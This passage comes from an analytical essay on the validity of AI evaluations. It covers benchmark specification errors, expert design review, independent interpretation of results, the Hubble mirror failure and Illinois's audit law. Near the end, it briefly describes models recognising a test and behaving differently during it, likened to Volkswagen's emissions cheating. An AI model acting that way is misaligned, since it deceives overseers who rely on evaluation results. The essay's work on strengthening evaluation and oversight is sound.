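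These omissions don't prove that the benchmarks have specification errors. A designer can measure the right thing without defining it, and statistical tests wouldn't reveal a wrong specification. The missing definitions matter most for a design review, because without a definition the reviewer has nothing to compare the tasks with.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The first is to define the phenomenon precisely, state which aspects of it the benchmark excludes, and measure its components separately. If the insurer had scored accuracy, referral and urgency separately, the 300 mild replies would have failed on urgency. The next recommendation is to control for unrelated abilities. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a particular output format, which is itself difficult for some models. Bean and colleagues also want designers to sample tasks from the whole range they intend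 to cover, and to report the weaknesses of any data they reuse. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict its performance with larger numbers.

This is good advice, but designers can't list an exclusion they haven't thought of. An engineer who has never considered urgency will leave it off both the form and the list of excluded aspects. A checklist therefore works better when someone with different knowledge uses it.

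The reviewers in this study were experts in language models and machine learning, not in medicine or law, so they could more easily tell whether a definition existed than whether it was good. They often disagreed even on these questions. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### When experts arrive and what they change

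*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team used its experts. The team, three developers at a private American university, was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. Szymanski joined them for 12 weeks and observed about 71 hours of their work.

The developers drafted the marking criteria themselves, using online guides to good practice. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's grades, and tried out the chatbot. They made the criteria more descriptive and clarified some of the wording and scales, but didn't change the structure much. Szymanski and colleagues attribute this partly to the format, because the experts couldn't see how an edit would affect the judge's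 grades. Some experts also found it hard to remember that they were reviewing the criteria and not the chatbot, and one wished they had received the draft beforehand.

Perhaps the draft was good and needed only small edits, or perhaps a finished draft limits what people think to question. We can't tell which from this study, because none of the experts wrote criteria from scratch.

The developers next asked the experts to grade answers, but this proved too tedious. The developers then graded the answers themselves, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the LLM judge's instructions until its rankings were closer to the manual ones. When they ran short of expert conversations for training the chatbot, they generated 1,000 synthetic ones, which they didn't have time to check directly.

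The developers also used the scores to decide which criteria mattered. If a criterion gave mostly perfect scores, the technical lead suspected it was unimportant and tried another that separated the models better. That makes sense for choosing between two models, but it is risky for safety. If two medical chatbots both recognised every emergency, a criterion for urgency would look useless. If the developers then replaced it, a later version could get worse at recognising emergencies without anyone noticing.

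This was one team at one university, so other teams may work differently. Some benchmark designers involve far more experts. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, had 71 from eight professional fields, and its review covered 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 scoring criteria. The instructions asked reviewers whether the criteria were complete and whether they allowed for valid alternative solutions. The question about completeness would let a doctor point out that urgency was missing, and the one about alternatives could have exposed SWE-bench's narrow tests. However, the designers later adapted the tasks and criteria, and selected among the criteria, without another human review, so the experts had not approved the final version.

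In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 outside experts assessed 18 metrics. For each metric, a reviewer read nine sample conversations and judged whether the metric was relevant and whether the conversations tested it properly. In ten of 33 cases, the reviewer recommended changing the metric's label, so experts evidently do object when asked. But on the four metrics with several reviewers, two reviewers gave the same rating only 44 to 73 per cent of the time, so a different expert might well have raised different objections.

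Some of this disagreement may be about the subject itself. Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, worked with journalists and found that their professional values conflicted across contexts and were too fluid to translate easily into metrics. A design review can reveal such a conflict, but somebody still has to decide which value the score will reflect.

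### How much does a correct design achieve?

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, measured what happens when an analyst receives a better design. The analysts were language models, and the task was to estimate the effect of one thing on another in economic data. The test had four steps:

1. The model read a description of a real study and committed to a design, including the effect to estimate, the groups to compare and the method.
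2. In a fresh session, it wrote code to apply that design to artificial data with the same structure as the study.
3. A program compared the model's estimate and standard error with those from a fixed reference analysis of the same data.
4. The researchers repeated the second and third steps with a reference design in place of the model's own.

Nine models working on 23 studies matched both reference values in 15.0 per cent of eligible runs when they used their own designs and in 51.5 per cent when they used the reference designs, a gain of 36.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 27 to 47). A correct design helped considerably, but nearly half the runs that had one still failed.

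Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from programs that didn't run. The published rates imply that only about 55 per cent of runs with the reference design executed, and some models hit a limit on output length. Where the code ran under both designs, the success rate rose from 35.9 to 98.5 per cent with the reference design. Those cases aren't a random sample, but the pattern is encouraging. A crash is easier to notice than a wrong design, which can produce an ordinary-looking estimate. In one early trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong figure, 5.075 instead of 1.428, because both applied a standard routine to a truncated range of data.

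The comparison tests more than design, because the reference designs also fixed practical conventions, such as how to calculate standard errors. Claude agents drafted the designs, with an author's approval, and the two Claude models in the study did best with them. Excluding those two models, the success rate rose from 9.3 to 39.4 per cent with the reference designs. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on six new studies, where the rate rose from 6.1 to 24.1 per cent. On the last two, the entire gain came from the Claude models, perhaps because they shared conventions with the agents that wrote the reference designs.

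The project also shows how much a verdict on a design can depend on what reviewers count as a fault. Language-model agents compared 187 of the models' designs with the reference designs, and at first only 12.3 per cent had no critical mismatch. Zhang and colleagues then stopped scoring one field and discarded 318 objections on points that the models' instructions hadn't settled. After that, 74.9 per cent of the same designs passed. Discarding those objections was fair to the models, but a reader who saw only one of the two figures would judge the models' ability to design studies very differently depending on which it was.

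CausalVerify differs from an expert design review in two ways. No independent human experts wrote the reference designs, and the research question was already fixed when each task began, so even an excellent design could answer the wrong question.

### How often are the experts right?

Expert review can't catch much if experts often miss errors in their own field. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using PhD students who had published in the relevant areas. The students proposed research questions, AI systems wrote reports on them, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among those the students checked, and planted an error in 120 of them. The students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

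Working without help, the students correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims, or 60.8 per cent. Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84 per cent, because 120 of them were planted errors. The students caught between 64 and 87 of those errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they accepted.

This result should worry anyone who treats an expert's label as the truth, but it isn't an estimate of how often experts miss a specification error. Checking one difficult claim can take hours, and the students had about 40 to check in each report. A reviewer of the insurer's plan would have only a few pages to read and could spend an afternoon on them.

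The students did much better as auditors. In each of three further rounds, an AI agent gave its own verdict with evidence, and the student decided whether to accept it. Accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent by the end, though practice may account for some of the gain, since no group rechecked the claims without an agent. In the first of these rounds, student and agent disagreed on 63 of the hidden claims, and the student's final answer was right on 51 of them. The agent helped when it supplied information the student lacked. On another 16 claims, both were wrong at the start, and the students corrected none of these because the agent's agreement gave them no reason to look again.

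Adding a second human expert didn't solve the problem either. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first. This raised agreement without necessarily improving accuracy.

The students had recorded their own verdicts before seeing the agent's, and this order probably matters. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 members of the public to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system. In the third case, the system's assessment contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first. This tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one receives is called *anchoring*.

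Judging first offered only limited protection. After seeing the wrong assessment, 43.2 per cent of those who had judged first gave the right final answer. Among those who saw the assessment first, 34.2 per cent were right when they responded to it, and the difference could be due to chance. Anchoring helped when the system was right. Of those who saw the assessment first, 63.2 per cent were right on both of the cases the system got right, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who judged first.

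Only 25 of the 150 participants in this experiment endorsed the wrong assessment, though many of the others moved just part of the way from it to the right answer. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on a University of New Hampshire site, therefore overstates the result when it cites the experiment as evidence that showing people the machine's verdict first "usually leads to blind agreement".

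Agudo's participants were laypeople judging mock criminal cases, so applying the result to design reviews takes some extrapolation. Still, it suggests that an evaluator should ask experts to write down what they would measure before showing them the draft. Szymanski's team showed its experts the draft first, and they made only small changes.

Experts who start from nothing have problems too, according to the same essay. It cites Shankar and colleagues (2024), who found that people revise their criteria as they grade, and that some criteria depend on the outputs they see. If so, experts can't specify everything in advance. A doctor might leave urgency off a written list because it seems too obvious, then object immediately on reading the chest-pain reply. Giving reviewers a few sample answers, without scores, would probably help.

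Experts can also share the designer's assumptions, especially experts the designer chose, as the engineer chose the pharmacists. Suppose an engineer has a 5 per cent chance of raising urgency and an emergency doctor has a 90 per cent chance. If ten engineers worked independently, there would be only about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them raised it, so one doctor would be more likely to raise it than all ten engineers together. But emergency doctors might give little thought to replies that frighten healthy people into calling an ambulance, which a family doctor might notice sooner.

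### Evaluations with and without review

No published study seems to have built the same evaluation with and without expert design review and compared how many specification errors remained. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) probably came closest in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*. They worked with social workers in American schools who use a chatbot to prepare for meetings with teachers.

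The researchers drafted a form with eight fields, including who uses the chatbot and what a good answer and a realistic prompt contain. Six social workers commented on the draft until everyone agreed, and pointed out missing factors and unclear categories. A language model then wrote test prompts from the completed form. For comparison, a model wrote prompts from a two-sentence description and some examples. Six social workers from the organisation read five prompts of each type and consistently found those based on the form more realistic.

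This is evidence that detailed guidance from experts improves test data. But experts also wrote the examples used for the comparison prompts, so both sets had expert input. The comparison also measured realism, and an evaluation can use realistic prompts and still score the wrong thing. The insurer's questions about chest pain, for example, may have been very realistic.

*Coverage*, one of the study's quality measures, has a similar limit. It is the extent to which a set of prompts includes all the groups of factors that the form implies. If the form doesn't mention emergencies, a set of prompts with no emergencies can still get the top score for coverage. The comments that revealed missing factors in the draft were therefore closer to a design review than the researchers' later measurements were.

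So far, the case for design review rests mainly on known failures, such as SWE-bench and the health-risk algorithm. We now know what the reviewer should have asked in those cases, and whom. The designers didn't know that at the time, and several of the audited benchmarks had expert reviewers who still missed errors.

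## What does independent interpretation of the results add?

A design review happens before there are any results, so the reviewers have to imagine what could go wrong. In *independent interpretation*, people who did not design the evaluation read the results after the run and judge what they show.

### A second reading of the same results

For the insurer's chatbot, the procedure could go like this:

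1. The engineer writes one sentence about what the score measures and seals it. Here it would be "how often the chatbot gives safe medical advice".
2. A colleague puts together a file of questions, full answers and pass or fail marks. It contains all 30 failures and 30 randomly chosen passes, but not the form, the evaluation's title or the engineer's conclusion.
3. Two or three outsiders read the file separately, including at least one who knows the subject. Each writes down what the marks seem to measure, the strongest claim they would support, and any mark that looks wrong.
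4. The colleague opens the engineer's sentence and compares it with theirs.
5. The engineer shows the outsiders the form and explains it. They may change their minds, but their first readings stay on record.

About nine of the 30 passing answers would be mild replies to emergencies. An emergency doctor would soon notice that the marks don't depend on how ill the writer is. She might write that they measure "whether the answer is accurate and mentions a doctor", which is a fair description of the form and very different from the engineer's sentence.

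The insurer could then narrow its claim or change the rule. If the doctor had agreed with the engineer, that would have been only modest evidence for the specification, because she might share the engineer's assumptions.

The outsiders first work without seeing the conclusion so that they don't anchor on it. But they can't tell what is missing from the target unless they know what it is, so they see everything in the last step.

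Replication and conformity audits also use outsiders, but they start from the designer's rule:

| Check | What the outsider works from | Question | Answer for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | The form, with new questions or new code | Does the rule give the same score again? | Yes, within one percentage point |
| Conformity audit | The form and the records of the run | Did the engineer follow the rule? | Yes |
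| Independent interpretation | The questions, answers and marks | What do these marks measure? | Accuracy and referral |

The evidence that this procedure works is indirect. It comes from a famous engineering failure and from recent experiments with AI analysts.

### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and announced two months later that an optical flaw prevented it from focusing properly. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the problem to the 2.4-metre main mirror. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished it into the wrong shape, with an error ten times larger than the specification allowed.

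Perkin-Elmer's staff polished the mirror in cycles and tested its shape with a reflective null corrector, a device made of two small mirrors and a lens. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, so the test led them to polish the mirror to the wrong shape. This was an implementation error, because the specified shape was correct. The case matters here because two other tests showed the error at the time.

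The first test used an inverse null corrector, which imitates the reflection from a perfect mirror. It would have shown no distortion if the main device had been sound. It showed a clear distortion, which the staff blamed on the inverse corrector's own lenses. The second test used a refractive null corrector, made only of lenses, to measure the curvature of the finished mirror. It showed the same kind of distortion, but the staff dismissed the result because they considered this device less precise than the main one.

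The mirror was off by 0.4 of a wavelength of light, an error large enough for less precise devices to detect. NASA's investigators found that the refractive corrector was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the inverse corrector to 0.14. The staff had wanted an accuracy of 0.01, which they thought only the main device could achieve, and this seems to have led them to ignore less accurate measurements. A rough check is often enough to catch a large error, including when outsiders read 60 answers because they can't read 1,000.

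Explaining away each result separately also hid their combined weight. Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance beforehand that the main device was faulty, and that each of the other devices always reveals a real fault but gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time. One alarm raises the chance of a fault to 9 per cent, so blaming the less trusted device is reasonable. Two independent alarms raise it to 34 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

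Some staff were deeply worried, but the investigators found no sign that anyone formally raised the concern outside the division that made the mirror. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), Lew Allen, who chaired the investigation, said senior personnel had dismissed the data, blaming faulty test equipment.

Whoever interprets contrary evidence needs enough knowledge to see a conflict and enough independence to report it. NASA's findings only partly support requiring that this person have no stake in the main measure. The investigators thought that the designer of the null correctors would probably have taken the data seriously if that person had followed how the division used the devices. The designer had a stake in the main device, but also knew what the others could detect. The quality inspectors had less at stake, but they were not optical experts and couldn't recognise that the results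 conflicted.

Such readers were available at Eastman Kodak, which had made a backup mirror and tested it with quite different techniques. Either the mirror or Kodak's instruments could have served as a cross-check, but nobody used them that way. The investigators admit that they judged this with hindsight and that the staff were under severe cost and schedule pressure.

### AI analysts who try other definitions

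Perkin-Elmer had contrary results but discounted them. Many evaluators have no contrary results because nobody has scored the same data under another definition. The preprint *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that scores the data from published research under another definition.

One agent reads a paper, its data and its code, and lists the choices that the researchers could reasonably have made differently. A second rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and chooses the significance test before anyone sees an estimate. A third runs the analysis under selected combinations of these options, and a fourth checks the code. A published conclusion *survives* a combination if the estimate points in the published direction and is statistically significant.

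Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal and produced 1,755 estimates. In one paper, on the effect of a policy change, the conclusion held in 58 per cent of the combinations that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2 per cent of those that used an alternative definition the second agent also considered valid. The paper had reported that its result was robust to this choice. All 216 estimates for this paper were positive, like the published one, so the definition affected the result's significance but not its direction.

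Gao and Xiao warn that a specification nobody proposes "casts no vote". This paper's overall survival rate was 30 per cent. If no agent had thought of the alternative definition, the rate would have been 58 per cent, and the result would have looked almost twice as robust. A similar omission did occur with another of the ten papers. The first system used a particular correction for existing trends in every analysis and found 10 per cent survival. When a model from a second company repeated the whole procedure, it never proposed that correction and found 46 per cent.

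The two models' ratings also differed more on measurement than on statistical technique. The ratings matched on 74 per cent of the shared options for how to estimate an effect, but on only 60 per cent of those for what to measure and on whom. The comparison is small, but it suggests that the choice of what to measure especially needs more than one reader.

The system differs from the insurer's procedure because its agents know the published conclusion from the start. Every option they propose must also rest on a variable or file in the paper's own data, so they can't use an outcome that nobody recorded. But it does suggest where an outsider should look first. In these papers, the choices that affected the conclusion most were often ones the researchers hadn't discussed, and when the researchers had explained an important choice, the reanalysis often supported it. (The ten papers were not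 a random sample, since Gao and Xiao chose five of them deliberately.)

An earlier stage of the project gives a reason to keep the outsiders apart. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents analyse the same stock-market data. Their estimates differed, and written reviews from other agents barely changed the spread. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports. Of those that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87 per cent switched to counting shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports rather than working out which measure was better.

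Replacing human readers with copies of one model would also narrow the range of interpretations. All 150 agents estimated the trend with the same basic method. In an earlier study of similar questions, more than half of the human teams used a different approach, which no agent tried. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this difference.

### What may an outside auditor question?

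Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires some AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It covers developers of the most computationally demanding models if they and their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had similar laws, but that only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. The state can fine a developer that skips the audit up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

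The Illinois General Assembly's bill created the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires these developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses how to assess them. The auditor checks compliance with this part of the law, assesses the developer's internal controls and explains any significant deviations.

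Suppose a framework treats a model as a biological risk if it answers 80 per cent of a set of written virology questions correctly. The auditor can check that the developer published the threshold, ran the test and applied the promised safeguards. But if the questions test textbook knowledge, and a model scoring 60 per cent can still guide someone through a dangerous laboratory procedure, the developer could still pass the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to "third-party verification", and the law does mostly require verification rather than validation.

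Two provisions of the Act leave room for broader questions. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A developer could invite these outsiders to challenge its tests, but it decides how much to ask of them. The same part of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might argue that a safety claim based on the virology questions is misleading. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a specification error usually comes from a designer who sincerely believes in the measure. An auditor may volunteer an opinion about the thresholds, but the law doesn't require one.

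Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept embedded outside evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord that month provided for an external auditor. How much either adds depends on the terms of the engagement. An embedded evaluator could have an advantage over an annual auditor, since they could read results while the designers were still arguing about them. But the worried staff at Perkin-Elmer also worked inside the organisation, and that helped them little. The evaluator would need access to the individual results and permission to publish a different interpretation. An external auditor whose only job was to confirm that a company's controls work would be in much the same position as the auditor in Illinois.

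Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for more than compliance audits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. The developer would no longer control these tests, but the testers would still need a specification for each risk, and "loss of control" is much harder to specify than the soundness of a wing.

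### Reviewing the measures themselves

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco want institutions whose main job is to examine the tests. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), they argue that AI oversight relies too heavily on fixed measurements. Once developers know how evaluators will judge a model, they start to optimise for the measure, which then stops tracking what it was supposed to. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them.

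They want to keep measurement, which they call unstable but not useless. They would replace the single score with several measures and have independent reviewers regularly check whether each one still measures what it is meant to measure. Every major evaluation framework would also expire on a set date unless someone had revalidated it. For a platform that measures user engagement, they would have engineers, independent researchers and affected users ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. If somebody had asked the insurer what would count as evidence of failure, the man with chest pain would have been a good answer.

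The argument applies better to measures that deteriorate than to measures that were wrong from the start. The insurer's form missed emergencies from its first day, before any developer had tried to exploit it. A review triggered by suspicious changes in the scores might never happen, because the chatbot could score a steady 97 per cent for years. An expiry date would eventually force a review, but the chatbot would be answering patients in the meantime.

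Gasser and colleagues also exaggerate when they describe models as absorbing an evaluation's lessons while it is happening. An ordinary evaluation doesn't change a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so lasting adaptation requires further training. But a model can still recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is enough to make the results misleading.

They also use Hubble as an example, and write that nobody used an effective independent cross-check. The word "effective" matters because two cross-checks had found the fault. A body that only commissioned more tests would not have solved Perkin-Elmer's problem. It would also have needed the authority to make someone explain the conflicting results.

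### Cost, secrecy, context and payment

An outside reading of the insurer's results would take 15 hours in total if three people each spent five minutes on each of 60 answers. Multiverse analysis, the statistical name for trying many defensible specifications, has also become much cheaper. Gao and Xiao's system cost between $28 and $96 per paper, while the human study that inspired their experiment with 150 agents took 343 researchers about 27 person-years of work. People still have to decide what a disagreement means, though, and reading is much slower when each result is the transcript of an AI agent working for hours. But skipping this work can cost more than it saves. When Perkin-Elmer finished polishing the mirror, it abandoned the final review of the data and reassigned the team to cut costs.

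Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. An outsider can't judge what a test of weapons knowledge measures without seeing the questions, and publishing them could help the wrong people. The Illinois Act gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, but lets developers require them to read it on the premises and restrict their notes. This probably works for a few dozen questions, but it would make it hard to compare a thousand answers carefully. The public gets a redacted report, and the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows.

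Secrecy can also extend beyond what needs to be secret. A classified military project at Perkin-Elmer's site at first limited how many NASA staff could enter, but NASA negotiated unlimited access. The restriction that mattered came from the division that made the mirror, which kept the room where staff assembled the test devices behind a coded lock. Quality inspectors from NASA and Perkin-Elmer didn't know anyone was building the devices there.

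Designers sometimes rightly object that outsiders lack context. A doctor who doesn't know that a separate system diverts emergencies before they reach the chatbot would wrongly object to the mild replies. The engineer therefore gets to explain the form after the first reading, and the insurer can then check whether the other system really catches emergencies. Even well-informed outsiders will disagree about some questions. Three models that assessed one of Gao and Xiao's papers disagreed about which significance test was appropriate. The result survived in none of the analyses under one test and in 38 per cent under another. Gao and Xiao observe that the two tests answer different questions, and they caution against treating any of their results as automatic verdicts.

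The objection about money is the hardest to answer. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. An auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to check only compliance and avoid awkward questions about the thresholds. A regulator could assign auditors instead, or developers could face several evaluators with different incentives, as Gasser and colleagues recommend.

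Even a well-chosen auditor isn't enough if the developer controls what happens to the findings. Perkin-Elmer's quality inspectors reported to the managers of the project they were inspecting, and NASA found no written evidence that the inspectors protested when the division shut them out of the tests. NASA recommended giving inspectors a separate line to top management and clear authority to stop work. For an outside reader of an AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent would be the right to publish an initial interpretation of the results, with any dangerous details removed, even if the developer disagrees with it.
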